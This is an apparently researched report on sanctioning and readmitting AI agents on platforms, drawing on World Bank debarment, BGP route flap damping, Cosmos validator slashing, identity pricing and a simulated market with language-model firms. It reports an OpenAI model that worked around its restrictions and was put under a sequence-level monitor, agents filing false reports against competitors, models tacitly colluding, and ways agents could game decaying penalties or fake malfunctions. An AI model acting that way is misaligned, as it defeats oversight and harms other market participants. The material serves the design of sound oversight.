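The World Bank's *ICO FAQs* (2023) explain that an Integrity Compliance Officer decides whether a sanctioned firm has met its conditions for release. The standard is public, and the World Bank's *Sanctions System* page lists the latest version, the Integrity Compliance Guidelines of November 2025. A firm that considers a refusal arbitrary can contest it before the Sanctions Board. Platforms need a similar appeal, because without one an official could make any suspension permanent by refusing release indefinitely.

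The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* lists 28 debarments that the Bank imposed in fiscal year 2025. All 28 allowed conditional release after a minimum period, which ranged from 15 months to five years and five months, with a median of two years. In the same year, according to Mondaq's *The World Bank Group Enforcement Trends and Insights from FY2025*, the compliance office worked with 101 sanctioned parties and released 18. Some of the others may still have been serving their minimum period, so these figures don't give a success rate.

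The Bank says its experience shows that rehabilitation is a key way to reduce risk, but the guidelines include no figures on how many released firms offend again. Its system is good evidence that an institution can run conditional release on a small scale. A platform with thousands of sanctioned agents could not review each one this way and would have to rely largely on automated tests.

### Testing a repaired model

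OpenAI used such tests in 2026, when it withdrew one of its own models from internal use and later brought it back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model could work on a task by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it worked around its restrictions in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

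Before restoring access, the company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep following instructions through long tasks. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The company also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

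OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it reported no serious circumvention since then.

This was containment with a conditional return, since nobody fined the model or expected it to learn from losing access. The conditions are a useful template for platforms: reproducing the failure, changing the agent, adding a safeguard that works even if the change does not, and restarting with limited rights. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker than the procedure, because OpenAI gave no catch rate, the replays could not reproduce the original situations exactly, and the company that wanted the model back also judged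 whether it was ready. For a third party's agent, the platform should choose the tests and keep some secret so that the operator cannot train the agent to pass them.

### Route flap damping: a record that fades

Internet routers have handled suspension and return automatically since the 1990s. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. If a connection keeps failing and recovering, its route "flaps", and routers across the internet have to process every change. In 1998, Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan described a remedy in *BGP Route Flap Damping* (RFC 2439).

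Each router keeps a penalty score for every route. A flap raises the score, and the router stops using the route when the score passes an upper limit. The score halves at a fixed interval, and once it falls below a lower limit, the router uses the route again. In a common default configuration, each withdrawal of a route added 1,000 points, the upper limit was 2,000, the reuse limit was 750 and the half-life was 15 minutes. No suspension lasted more than an hour. The time until a route returns is

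half-life × log₂(score / reuse limit)

A route with a score of 3,000 therefore returns after 15 × log₂(4) = 30 minutes. If it flaps while suspended, its score rises and it waits longer. Because the reuse limit is well below the upper limit, a route that has just returned can flap once without being suspended again.

The scheme needs no staff and gradually discounts old faults, but it punished many well-behaved routes. When a route disappears, routers try one alternative path after another before they settle, announcing each attempt to their neighbours. Distant routers counted each announcement as a separate flap. In 2002, Mao, Govindan, Varghese and Katz showed that a route withdrawn once and announced again could stay suppressed for up to an hour under the settings recommended at the time. The problem was worst for well-connected networks, because they had more alternative paths to try.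 Many operators switched damping off.

*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (RFC 7196, 2014), by Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, kept the mechanism but raised the recommended upper limit to at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. Measurements had shown that about 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages, so a much higher limit could still catch the blocks that caused the most. At 6,000, routers would suppress about 90% fewer address blocks than at 2,000 and still cut the number of updates by 19%.

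The higher limits also required a higher maximum score. With a one-hour maximum suppression time, a 15-minute half-life and a reuse limit of 750, the highest useful score is 750 × 2⁴ = 12,000, so a route could never exceed the cautious limit. The document therefore told manufacturers to allow scores of at least 50,000. It also suggested a test mode in which a router calculates penalties but suppresses nothing.

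Platforms can easily count one violation several times. If ten agents report the same late payment, the platform should add only one penalty to the record. A designer can also run a new scheme in test mode for a few weeks and check which agents it would have suspended.

Decay also leaves room for deliberate abuse. At 1,000 points per violation and a 15-minute half-life, an agent that breaks a rule every 15 minutes never scores above 2,000. If the suspension limit is 6,000, it can break a rule about every four minutes without ever being suspended. This is mostly tolerable in routers because flaps are usually faults rather than deliberate abuse. Where violations are profitable, the platform should keep a second score with a much longer half-life or sanction each violation separately.

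### Cosmos validators: return for downtime, a ban for double-signing

The Cosmos Hub, a blockchain, treats the two kinds of violation differently. Its participants, called validators, confirm blocks of transactions by signing them. Each validator puts up a stake, a deposit of tokens that includes tokens from other holders who choose to back it. The software takes part of the stake if the validator breaks certain rules. The network's members can change the penalties by vote, and these are long-standing values:

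| | Downtime | Double-signing |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Missing more than 95% of the last 10,000 blocks | Signing two conflicting blocks at the same position in the chain |
| Loss of stake | 0.01% | 5% |
| Exclusion | At least ten minutes, until the operator asks to return | Permanent for that validator's signing key |

Downtime is usually an accident, and the network continues as long as enough other validators sign. After ten minutes, the operator can send a request to return. The request shows at most that somebody is paying attention, and an operator could write a script to send it automatically. The software doesn't check whether the operator has replaced the failed server. It also clears the count of missed blocks, so that the validator does not immediately lose its place again. These rules are lenient, but another such failure would do the network little harm.

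Double-signing could let two versions of the ledger coexist, with the same tokens spent in each. Two conflicting signatures from one key prove that double-signing happened, but not that it was deliberate. An operator can double-sign by accident, for example by starting a backup server while the main one is still running.

The rules make some allowance for mistakes. A misconfigured server may double-sign many blocks before anyone notices, so the software takes the 5% penalty only once, to avoid punishing one mistake many times, and then bars the key. The bar has to be immediate because, with the penalty capped, a validator that stayed would have no deterrent to further violations.

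The ban applies to the key, so the operator can start again as a new validator, though it has to persuade its backers to move their tokens.

### How long a record should last

The warning in the example market is a record with a fixed lifetime. An agent that exploits it gains 16 on average, from four violations, before each warning. If it then complies for m rounds until the warning lapses, and starts again, it gains about

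16 / (4 + m)

per round. The table compares this gain with what happens to agents that always comply.

| Lifetime of the record | Gain per round from cycling | Share of rounds with a violation | Chance that a wrongly warned agent is flagged again before the record lapses | Complying agents suspended within 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 1.1 | 29% | 18% | 13% |
| 20 rounds | 0.7 | 17% | 33% | 20% |
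| 36 rounds | 0.4 | 10% | 52% | 25% |
| 76 rounds | 0.2 | 5% | 78% | 26% |

The second and third columns leave out false flags during the warning. At ten rounds, including them makes little difference, lowering the figure from 29% to 26%. At 36 rounds, a cycling agent receives about one false flag per cycle, which suspends it and restarts its record, so it violates in about 7% of rounds instead of 10%.

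Suppose a violation does 30 units of harm to the other agents. Lengthening the record from 10 rounds to 36 reduces the harm each cycling agent does from about 7.7 to 2.0 per round. In the long run, a complying agent would spend 2.0% of its time suspended instead of 0.7%, which lowers its income by 0.13 per round. If the cycling agents' lost income is also counted, the longer record is worthwhile once about 3% of agents cycle.

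Even a permanent record would not deter a calculating agent's first violations if the next step is only a two-round suspension. It would only prevent the agent from exploiting the warning more than once.

Records also need to last longer on a platform that inspects rarely. With detection probability d, gain g and a record that lasts m rounds, the gain from cycling is g / (1 + dm). If d halves to 0.125, the record has to last 72 rounds instead of 36 to keep the gain from cycling at 0.4.

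A longer-lasting record also makes a new identity more attractive. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of reputation in agent markets, assumes that after misconduct an agent either continues with a damaged record or returns under a new identity. In the example market, a clean record is worth 2.7 more to a complying agent than a record with a new ten-round warning, and 4.8 more than one with a new 36-round warning. If a new identity costs less than this difference, even an honest operator who was wrongly flagged would save money by abandoning the old one.

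One compromise is to keep a first warning on record briefly and extend the period after each repetition, for example from 10 rounds to 20 and then 40. Most wrongly flagged agents would clear their record quickly, while a cycling agent would wait longer each time. The platform has to store earlier warnings after they lapse, and it should publish how long it will store them.

### How people behave after readmission

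Temporary exclusion is a milder penalty than permanent exclusion, so it may deter less, and experiments with people suggest that it does. Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, placed 208 participants in groups of four for 20 periods. In a full group, each member could take up to 20 units from a shared account of 80. Every unit left in the account paid 0.4 units to each member, so each member earned the most by taking the maximum, even though the group earned the most if nobody took anything.

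In some groups, two votes were enough to exclude a member. The excluded member received 10 units per period, about half the usual earnings, and then rejoined the same group automatically. Exclusion lasted one period in some groups and three in others. A third set of groups voted on the length, up to three periods.

| | No exclusion | One period | Three periods | Length chosen by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
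| Average units taken per period | 16.9 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings per period, including excluded members | 21.9 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 22.5 |

Members took about half as much when exclusion lasted three periods instead of one. All the groups with exclusion behaved much alike in the first period, so people seem to have responded to the length of exclusion only as the game went on. Exclusion of any length made little difference to average earnings, because it also kept people from earning.

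Irreversible exclusion appears to deter more than temporary exclusion. Kittel and Neuhofer, in *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game*, found higher contributions under irreversible exclusion than under one-period exclusion, according to a summary by Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez (2021) in *Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups*. Kittel and Neuhofer started from the theoretical prediction that the length of exclusion should not matter when voting is costly, since selfish members would never vote to exclude anyone. Baier and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sheremeta and others in which one-period exclusion raised contributions, but people did not keep to the norm once they could no longer exclude anyone.

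These results are consistent with the example market, where two rounds of exclusion deter as well as a permanent ban. The agents in that market calculate exactly, while the participants had to estimate how likely exclusion was and how much they would lose by it. This is another reason to leave a margin above the calculated minimum.

Solda and Villeval also followed the excluded members after their return. When the rules fixed the length of exclusion, members returning after three periods took about four units less than those returning after one, allowing for their earlier behaviour. But when the group chose the length, members excluded for two or three periods took about three units more than those excluded for one. Groups had imposed longer exclusions on habitual offenders, so the members excluded for longer may simply have been more selfish. They may also have been angry or trying to make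 up for lost earnings.

Some returning members tried to take revenge by voting to exclude everyone else in the group. When exclusion could only last one period, 43% of returning members did this. When the group could have excluded them for three periods but chose one, only 8% did, compared with 46% of those excluded for the full three. People apparently saw a short exclusion as lenient when they knew that the group could have been harsher. A platform can show that it is being lenient by stating in its notice which heavier sanction it could have imposed and why it didn't.

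In the experiment by Baier and colleagues, members of four-person teams could produce income or steal it from each other, and two votes excluded a member for one period. Members returning from exclusion reduced their theft by about 1.1 tokens out of ten compared with two periods earlier, relative to members who had stayed. Part of this fall may have happened anyway, because teams tend to exclude people after unusually bad periods. Comparing returning members with their own earlier average gives a smaller fall of about 0.4 tokens.

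Returning members were also more likely to be excluded again, even after Baier and colleagues controlled for their behaviour. Their teammates did not steal more from them. Returning members with lower productivity retaliated by voting more often to exclude others.

The prison studies that Solda and Villeval review have mixed results on whether longer exclusion reduces reoffending. One estimated that an extra month in prison lowers the chance of reoffending by about one percentage point, while another found that randomly assigned differences in sentence length had no effect.

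Whether language-model agents bear grudges needs testing, but a platform can guard against both stigma and revenge with little effort. To avoid stigma, the verifier should judge a new accusation without seeing the accused agent's earlier sanctions, which matter only when the platform chooses the next sanction. To limit revenge, the platform can require corroboration when a newly readmitted agent reports someone who had reported it.

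### When permanent exclusion is justified

The World Bank reserves indefinite debarment for severe misconduct where it has no reasonable grounds to think imposing conditions could rehabilitate the offender. It expects to use this sanction mostly against individuals, companies they closely control and shell companies. A large firm can replace the managers responsible and install new controls, but a shell company has little to reform.

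For software agents, the ability to demonstrate a repair is a better criterion for reinstatement than the severity of the violation alone. Suppose an agent's future work is worth 200 to the market, the discounted value of earning 10 per round forever. If the agent will face the situation that caused its failure one more time, and another failure would cost 10,000, readmission is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 200 / 10,000, or 2%.

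The operator can support such a claim with tests. If the true chance of failure were 2%, the agent would pass 149 independent tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so 149 straight passes are reasonable evidence that the chance is lower. A platform can run that many tests. If another failure would cost 1,000,000, the acceptable chance falls to 0.02%, and equally strong evidence requires about 15,000 tests.

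Permanent exclusion is justified when the tests required for reinstatement are impractical, or when the agent may behave differently in a test than in real use. It should also require strong evidence of the original violation, as in double-signing. A severe violation with an obvious, repairable cause does not justify permanent exclusion, because the platform can check the repair, for example by confirming that an operator has revoked a stolen password.

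A permanent ban should cover no more than what failed. If one version of an agent cannot be shown to be safe, the platform can bar that version permanently and let the operator submit another for testing. Barring the operator makes sense when the operator caused the violation deliberately or has repeatedly submitted false repairs.

Excluding an agent can also stop its sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework in which revoking an agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from the agent's own, including those of its sub-agents. This prevents the agent from continuing to act through them, but it may also interrupt legitimate work. The paper cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting may cause significant economic loss. The platform should therefore decide who will complete or cancel the agent's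 open transactions before a permanent exclusion takes effect.

A suspension without an end date needs regular review for the same reasons. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) considers AI systems that might count as persons, and proposes immediate quarantine after a serious harm, followed by a trial with a higher burden of proof. It points out that a temporary suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion, which holds in practice even for agents without any moral claims.

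### Replacing an agent instead of reinstating it

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes replacing offending agents rather than rehabilitating them, as part of a blockchain-based economy of software agents. Enforcement agents collect the audit records, an institution carries out the sanction, and a political body updates the rules for everyone. The system then takes the offender's stake and stops its payments. Ruan would also bar the offender from re-entry and use its capital to fund replacements. The proposal comes from the project's own working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, and the paper's case study illustrates the design but does not test this sanction.

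It is reasonable to argue that permanent exclusion is easier to justify for a software agent than for a person. A person who loses their livelihood suffers, and training a successor can take years. A platform can start another software agent within minutes, without investigating why the old one failed. In the calculation above, permanent exclusion costs the market 200 only if nobody takes over the agent's work. If a replacement can do the same work immediately, the loss shrinks to the cost of switching, and even a small risk of another violation justifies exclusion.

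A replacement agent is only safer if it differs from the original in whatever caused the violation. A new agent with the same model, prompt and tools will probably fail in the same way, and its clean record will hide the risk. To know that a replacement is different, the platform has to find the cause, which is most of the work of repairing the original. The original may also have learned its customers' needs over many rounds. Copying its memory to the replacement preserves that knowledge but may carry over the fault as well.

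False flags are a more serious objection. If the platform replaced agents at the first finding, it would remove as many complying agents as permanent exclusion does, and their operators would lose their capital as well as their future income. Funding replacements with confiscated capital also gives the suppliers of replacements a reason to file false reports. Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents filed false reports even when the only reward was having one less competitor. If a platform confiscates capital at all, it should use the money to compensate the victims first and not pay the rest to the offender's competitors.

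No experiment has compared replacement with reinstatement. It seems better to replace an agent when it is inexpensive, interchangeable and faulty for a known reason that its successor does not share, and to repair it when its experience is valuable or the finding against it is uncertain. In both cases, the record should follow the component that failed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the question of whether sanctioned operators should be able to create new agents, and describes systems in which new agents inherit a reputation from their creators. A milder rule than a ban would let the operator deploy a replacement but start it on probation if it uses the same model and instructions as the agent it replaces.

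## Making the sanction reach the right party: new identities, copies and operators

An operator whose agent is sanctioned can accept the sanction or start again under a new name. If operators can create new names freely, any of them can avoid a suspension or a warning this way. The platform can respond by distrusting every newcomer, but this also penalizes honest newcomers for what others did.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

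*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much players lose through this distrust. In its model, players meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each period, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but no one can tell a player who has taken a new name from a newcomer.

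If names were permanent, a simple rule would keep everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers and with players who followed the rule last time, and defect against those who broke it. This fails when players can change names at will, because a player can cheat, gain 1, and return under a new name to be treated as a newcomer. If all players instead stopped cooperating whenever anybody cheated, cooperation in a large population would collapse at once, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

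What does work is making newcomers pay dues. They cooperate, while established players defect against them a little more than half of the time. A newcomer loses about 1 this way, roughly what a cheat gains, so a new name is no longer worth having. Newcomers who stay recover about half of this loss by collecting dues from later arrivals. The average payoff per period is

1 − α / (2 − α)

where α is the share of players who leave each period, and full cooperation would give 1. If players stay for 50 periods on average, dues cost them about 1% of their payoff. If they stay for five, the cost is 11%, so distrust is most expensive in markets with a high turnover.

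Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better. One of their examples of dues in practice is the online trading of cards for the game Magic between strangers, where the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first and hope the other would reciprocate.

The proof covers communities whose members enforce the rules only by how they treat each other. A platform that can hold money or verify operators has better options.

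### The price of an identity in the example market

After a flag, an operator compares the sanction with the price of a new identity and chooses whichever is cheaper. The condition for deterrence therefore becomes

(d − f) × (sanction or price of a new identity, whichever is lower) ≥ gain from the violation

With a gain of 4 and a difference of 0.23 between the two probabilities, a new identity must cost at least 17.4. Harsher sanctions cannot make up for a lower price. For example, if a new identity costs 5, permanent exclusion deters no more than a fine of 5.

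A scheme with heavy later sanctions needs an even higher price for new identities. If a 27-round suspension follows a warning, an operator would pay up to about 142 for a clean identity to avoid the wait. At any lower price, the operator can buy a new identity and lose less than it would by serving the suspension.

A price of 17.4 is also well above the 2.7 an honest operator would gain by escaping a ten-round warning, so an honest operator warned by mistake does better to wait for the warning to expire.

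### Four ways to raise the price

| Measure | Cost to an honest newcomer in the example market | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration fee of 17.4 | 17.4, or about 9% of the value of taking part | Keeps out agents that need the market only briefly |
| Refundable deposit of 17.4 | About 7 for a stay of 10 rounds and 16 for 50 rounds, if the platform pays no interest | The operator needs the money in advance |
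| Probation at half income for four rounds | About 18.5 | Wastes work that the newcomer could have done |
| Identity tied to a verified operator | The cost of one verification | Somebody has to know who the operator is |

A fee itself wastes little, because someone else receives the money. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing it among existing players, but this would encourage some to stay just to collect, and players who leave early would not recover what they paid. They also show that one fee rarely suits everyone. Suppose players can earn about 10 in total, and the wealthy ones care a hundredth as much about money as the others. Deterring a wealthy player from cheating to gain 1 would then require a fee of at least 100, which the other players would not pay.

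On a trading platform, differences in volume cause the same problem. An agent that could gain 400 from one violation needs an identity worth about 1,740, but requiring that much of every agent would exclude most small traders. The platform can solve this by tying the deposit to the agent's trading limit, so that small traders pay little and large traders risk more.

Deposits are better than fees for agents that stay briefly, though the advantage shrinks the longer the money stays locked up. A deposit raises the price of a new identity only if operators lose the deposit when they abandon an identity under sanction. Someone has to decide when that has happened, which Friedman and Resnick saw as a drawback because many internet users distrusted central authorities. A platform that already rules on violations has such an authority.

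Friedman and Resnick find that probation, in which newcomers start with small stakes, is less efficient than having newcomers pay established players. But probation limits the harm a bad newcomer can do, which a fee or deposit does not. Johnson uses it in the protocol for shared knowledge bases, where newcomers cannot review others' work and their own contributions receive extra scrutiny. He concedes that this is a weak barrier against an attacker who creates thousands of identities and waits, so he recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities and imposing registration costs on operators.

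Tying identities to operators addresses the cause of the problem, because a person or company is harder to duplicate than a program. It need not reveal who the operator is. Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which an intermediary issues only once to each person in a community. They explain the cryptography with an envelope. The applicant puts a new pseudonym and a sheet of carbon paper inside, seals the envelope and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and also signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies this signature onto the pseudonym. The pseudonym is now certified, though the intermediary has never seen it. Other players cooperate only with certified names, which restores full cooperation apart from mistakes.

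For software agents, the intermediary should issue these identifiers to operators, who can then register any number of agents under them. The platform could exclude an anonymous operator and keep its deposit, but victims could not recover any loss beyond the deposit. Where violations can cause large losses, someone needs to be able to identify the operator.

### One model, many copies

When an operator runs ten copies of the same program, a platform may see ten accounts. It is then unclear whether a flag against one copy should count against the others.

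Suppose all ten copies violate a rule in the same round. The probability that the platform detects at least one is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%, so it may seem sensible to sanction all ten after a single flag. But if all ten comply, there is still an 18% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring two flags in the same round works much better:

| Rule | Chance of a sanction if all copies violate | Chance of a sanction if all comply | Ratio |
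|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each copy alone | 25% | 2% | 12.5 |
| Sanction all ten after one flag | 94% | 18% | 5.2 |
| Sanction all ten after two flags | 76% | 1.6% | 47 |

With the two-flag rule, a fine of about 5.4 per copy is enough to deter violations by the whole group, compared with 17.4 when the platform judges each copy alone. The calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but copies of one program may all make the same unusual, legitimate trade. A reviewer should therefore check whether the flags have a common innocent cause. An operator could avoid the two-flag rule by letting only one copy violate in each round, so the platform has to keep the ordinary sanction for single flags.

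A rule that sanctions operators after a fixed number of flags would punish large operators for their size, because an operator with 1,000 complying agents would receive about 20 false flags per round. The platform should instead base sanctions on the proportion of an operator's agents that it flags.

Updates also make an agent's identity unclear. Idowu and colleagues consider it a fundamental open question how much a developer must change a sanctioned model before it becomes a new entity. A platform can largely avoid this question by separating the record from the restriction. Debts and past violations stay with the account and its operator, however much the software changes. If the platform restricted an agent because of a fault, the restriction applies to every version that may still have the fault and ends when tests show that the fault is gone. An update can also introduce a fault into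 an agent with an excellent record, so the platform should require operators to report updates and may lower the agent's trading limits for a few rounds afterwards.

### Choosing the target

A platform can sanction one running copy of an agent (an instance), the account it trades through, a version of the model with its prompt and tools, or the operator.

| Target | Deterrence | Containment | Repair |
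|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Almost none, since a new copy can start at once | Immediate, but only for this copy | None |
| Account | Limited by the price of a new account | Lasts until the operator opens another | Up to the balance and deposit |
| Model version | Weak if the operator can easily switch, but stronger for a developer who loses customers | Best for a fault that many copies share | None by itself |
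| Operator | Strongest, since the operator receives the gains and controls the agents | Very broad, and also stops agents that work well | Up to everything the operator owns |

In most serious cases, sanctions should have more than one target. Suppose an agent sells the same item to several buyers. The platform should stop the instance immediately, freeze the account so that the money stays available for refunds, check other accounts that use the same version, and then bill the operator. If one fault caused all the sales, the platform can record a single violation, much as Cosmos applies its double-signing penalty only once, but every buyer still needs a refund.

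Sanctions on a version of an agent can affect operators who did nothing wrong. A hundred small businesses may use the same agent from one supplier, and barring that version stops all their agents. The bar is justified while the fault could recur, but the violation should not go on the records of businesses whose agents never committed it.

### Sanctions for agents that forget

An agent without memory can lose its reviewing rights in one session and try to review again in the next. In Johnson's protocol, the platform therefore enforces every restriction by refusing the restricted action.

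Sanctions in the protocol escalate from warnings to rate limits, loss of privileges and finally bans. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system count for much more than poor content, which counts for little. Agents and operators can query the published status, but a platform could also include it in its reply whenever the agent connects, since an agent that forgets a sanction may not check for one. An operator who receives notice of a serious sanction can pause the agent, fix the problem and resume.

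Malfunctioning agents are handled separately. If an agent's errors look random, such as badly formatted or duplicate submissions, the platform quarantines it, which reduces its influence but does not add to the violation count that determines its next sanction. An operator can also start a quarantine by reporting that the agent is faulty. If nobody repairs the agent before the quarantine ends, the ordinary sanctions apply. Without this time limit, reviewers would keep checking the work of an agent that nobody intends to fix.

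The difficult step is telling a fault from an attack. Johnson treats random errors as a sign of malfunction, and errors that depend systematically on the contribution's quality as a sign of bad intent. Many real faults fit neither description. For example, a script that submits the same faulty order every hour makes regular errors without any bad intent. An attacker could also add random errors to look like a malfunctioning agent.

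If quarantine leaves no mark on the record, an operator in the example market could also break the rules for profit and report a malfunction whenever the platform noticed. To prevent this, the platform can accept such a report only if it arrives before the flag, require the operator to return the gain in every case, and limit how often an agent can use quarantine within a given period.

Johnson's simulation didn't test any of this because no agent reached even the first level of sanctions in any of the 60 runs. He suggests that the reputation system may have reduced bad agents' influence before they collected enough violations, or that the thresholds were too lenient.

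### Identifiers and the person behind the agent

To apply a sanction to the right target, a platform needs an identifier for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* reviews the current work, most of which identifies running software or accounts rather than the people responsible for them:

- SPIFFE, a set of technical standards, gives each running program a cryptographic identity document. It identifies a process within one operator's infrastructure, or in infrastructure linked to it.
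- Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity and requires a sponsor, a person or group accountable for it. Other organisations cannot check who the sponsor is or whether the identity is still active.
- Decentralised identifiers, a web standard, do not depend on a single provider. They do not prove that an agent has authority to act, or that nobody has modified it since it received its credentials.
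- Research proposals by Chan and colleagues and by South and colleagues would link agents to their users or deployers, and South and colleagues would do so by extending existing login standards.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a public registry in which each agent has an entry tied to an identified legal person, such as a company. Before an agent takes an action with legal consequences, a separate software component checks the action against the contracts that govern the agent. The component can allow the action, deny it, refer it to a responsible person or pass it to another control system.

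Several features of the proposal would help sanctions reach their target. The public entry contains no names, but the registrar knows who is behind it and refuses to register new agents for a person whose earlier agents lost their registration. This would make whitewashing as hard as finding a new legal person. An agent that copies itself must register each copy under a separate entry, and no copy can have wider permissions than the agent that created it. Credentials also expire, which limits how long a sanctioned agent can deal with a trading partner that has not yet heard of the sanction.

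The proposal also allows partial sanctions. If shutting an agent down would cause a large loss, its controllers can instead narrow what it may do. The contracts can also give the responsible party notice and time to remedy a breach before the agent loses its authority. If they also state which remedy restores the original permissions and who confirms it, they create a restorative path with legal force. Under the rules for automated monitoring, a monitor that learns from past decisions may narrow an agent's authority by itself, but the responsible people must approve an amendment to extend that authority beyond the existing contracts. A platform could sensibly divide the work in the same way, letting software impose an urgent restriction and having a person approve the return of dangerous permissions.

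The proposal is untested, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question. It also depends on wide adoption. It does not stop anyone from running an unregistered copy on private hardware, although registered trading partners would refuse to deal with it. A single platform can adopt the most useful parts without new legislation by verifying operators when they join and requiring every copy to have its own entry.

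### Is it enough to hold the operator liable?

Sanctions on agents may seem unnecessary if the operator pays every fine, carries out every repair and remembers every warning. There is already legal support for holding operators responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A general rule that operators answer for their agents would also be simpler than a system of graduated sanctions for software.

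This argument is largely right about deterrence and repair, since the money comes from the operator in any case. But liability usually means compensating victims, which is sometimes too little to deter violations. With the example market's detection and false-flag probabilities, compensation alone makes a violation unprofitable only if it causes at least 17.4 of harm. A violation that earns 4 and causes 8 of harm would still be profitable, so the operator needs to face a penalty on top of compensation.

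Liability also works too slowly to contain harm. If a violator costs the others 30 per round and a legal claim takes 100 rounds to decide, they lose 3,000 before the decision, and the operator may be unable to pay. Many violations are too small to justify a claim. A platform can suspend the agent in the same round, even before it has identified the operator.

Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions could unfairly penalise organisations for behaviour that emerged between agents and nobody programmed. In such cases, it seems fairer to restrict the agents first and fine the operator only if it fails to act on the notice than to fine it immediately. Compensation is a separate matter, since somebody has to bear the loss. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that developers, operators, platforms and customers agree in advance how to divide the loss, so that they can price the risk and insure against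 it.

Liability gives operators a reason to want restrictions on their own agents. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can still be bound by deals the agent makes after the company withdraws that authority, if the other party acts in good faith and has not heard of the withdrawal. An agent can make many such deals before a conventional notice reaches its trading partners. If the platform blocks the agent and shows its status to every trading partner, the operator's losses stop growing.

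## A worked implementation: sanctions on colluding language-model firms

*Institutional AI*, a January 2026 paper by Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, combines many of the elements described so far in one working scheme. Language models run competing firms in a simulated market. Software warns, fines or suspends firms that appear to collude, and lets them regain good standing.

The scheme applies a wider framework, also called Institutional AI, which Pierucci and colleagues set out in a companion paper. They argue that neither training nor written instructions can guarantee how a capable model will behave. A model may have learned a different goal from the one its developers intended, or it may ignore an instruction that conflicts with its goal. Like Bisconti and colleagues, they also argue that individually safe models can fail as a group. The framework therefore places safeguards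 in the agents' environment and is meant to make compliance the most profitable choice.

Sanctions can work only if the institution controls something the agents pursue, as *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out. The simulated market meets this condition because the models are instructed to maximise profit and the scheme can take profit away.

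### How two firms divide a market

In a *Cournot market*, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Here two firms sell two products, A and B. The price of each product is

price = 100 − total output / 2

Firm 1 can make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, while Firm 2 has the opposite costs. Neither can make more than 100 units per round.

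Under competition, each firm produces whatever earns it the most given the other's output. Firm 1 makes 46.7 units of A and 26.7 of B, Firm 2 does the reverse, and both products sell for 63.3. Each firm earns 1,444 per round. The experiment uses this outcome, the *Cournot–Nash equilibrium*, as its benchmark for competition.

The firms can earn more through *market division*, in which each leaves one product to the other. If Firm 1 makes only A, Firm 2 makes only B, and each makes 60 units, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Either firm could earn 2,000 in a single round by also selling 20 units of the other's product. As in Green and Porter's cartel, only the prospect of later losses deters each firm from doing so.

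In an earlier study, Lin and colleagues found that firms run by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 quickly divided a market like this one, although they had not been told to collude and could not exchange messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept this setting. Each model sees up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities, market shares and profits, and writes notes to itself about its plans and what it has learned.

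### A rulebook that software can execute

At the start of each governed run, the system writes a *manifest*, a public file that contains the governance graph. It lists the statuses a firm can hold, the permitted moves between them, the evidence that triggers each move, the fines and the timing. The software can carry out only the moves in this file. It records each action in an append-only log, along with a digital fingerprint of the manifest. Any change to the rules produces a different fingerprint, so an auditor can check which version of the rules applied when a firm received a fine.

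Each rule has six parts, following a grammar that Crawford and Ostrom first published in 1995 with five. The paper gives this example:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute (who) | Any firm in the market |
| Deontic (must, may or must not) | Must |
| Aim (the action) | Choose quantities independently |
| Object (what the action applies to) | The firm's quantity decision |
| Condition (when the rule takes effect) | The detector finds evidence of collusion in the public market data |
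| Or else (the consequence) | The firm moves from Active to Warning |

The rule requires independence, which market data cannot show directly, so the software checks for patterns in output. A firm that specialises in A only because A is cheaper for it to make may trigger the condition even though it has followed the wording of the rule.

The grammar has no separate part for repair. The manifest lists the ways back to good standing as further moves in the graph but does not provide for compensating customers who overpaid.

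### The Oracle and the Controller

A program called the *Oracle* looks for violations. It applies fixed thresholds to the market data and doesn't use a language model. Four patterns can lead it to open a case:

- The firms change their output by a large percentage in the same direction in one round.
- The firms' outputs of a product stay unusually close to each other for several rounds.
- One firm dominates the sales of a product.
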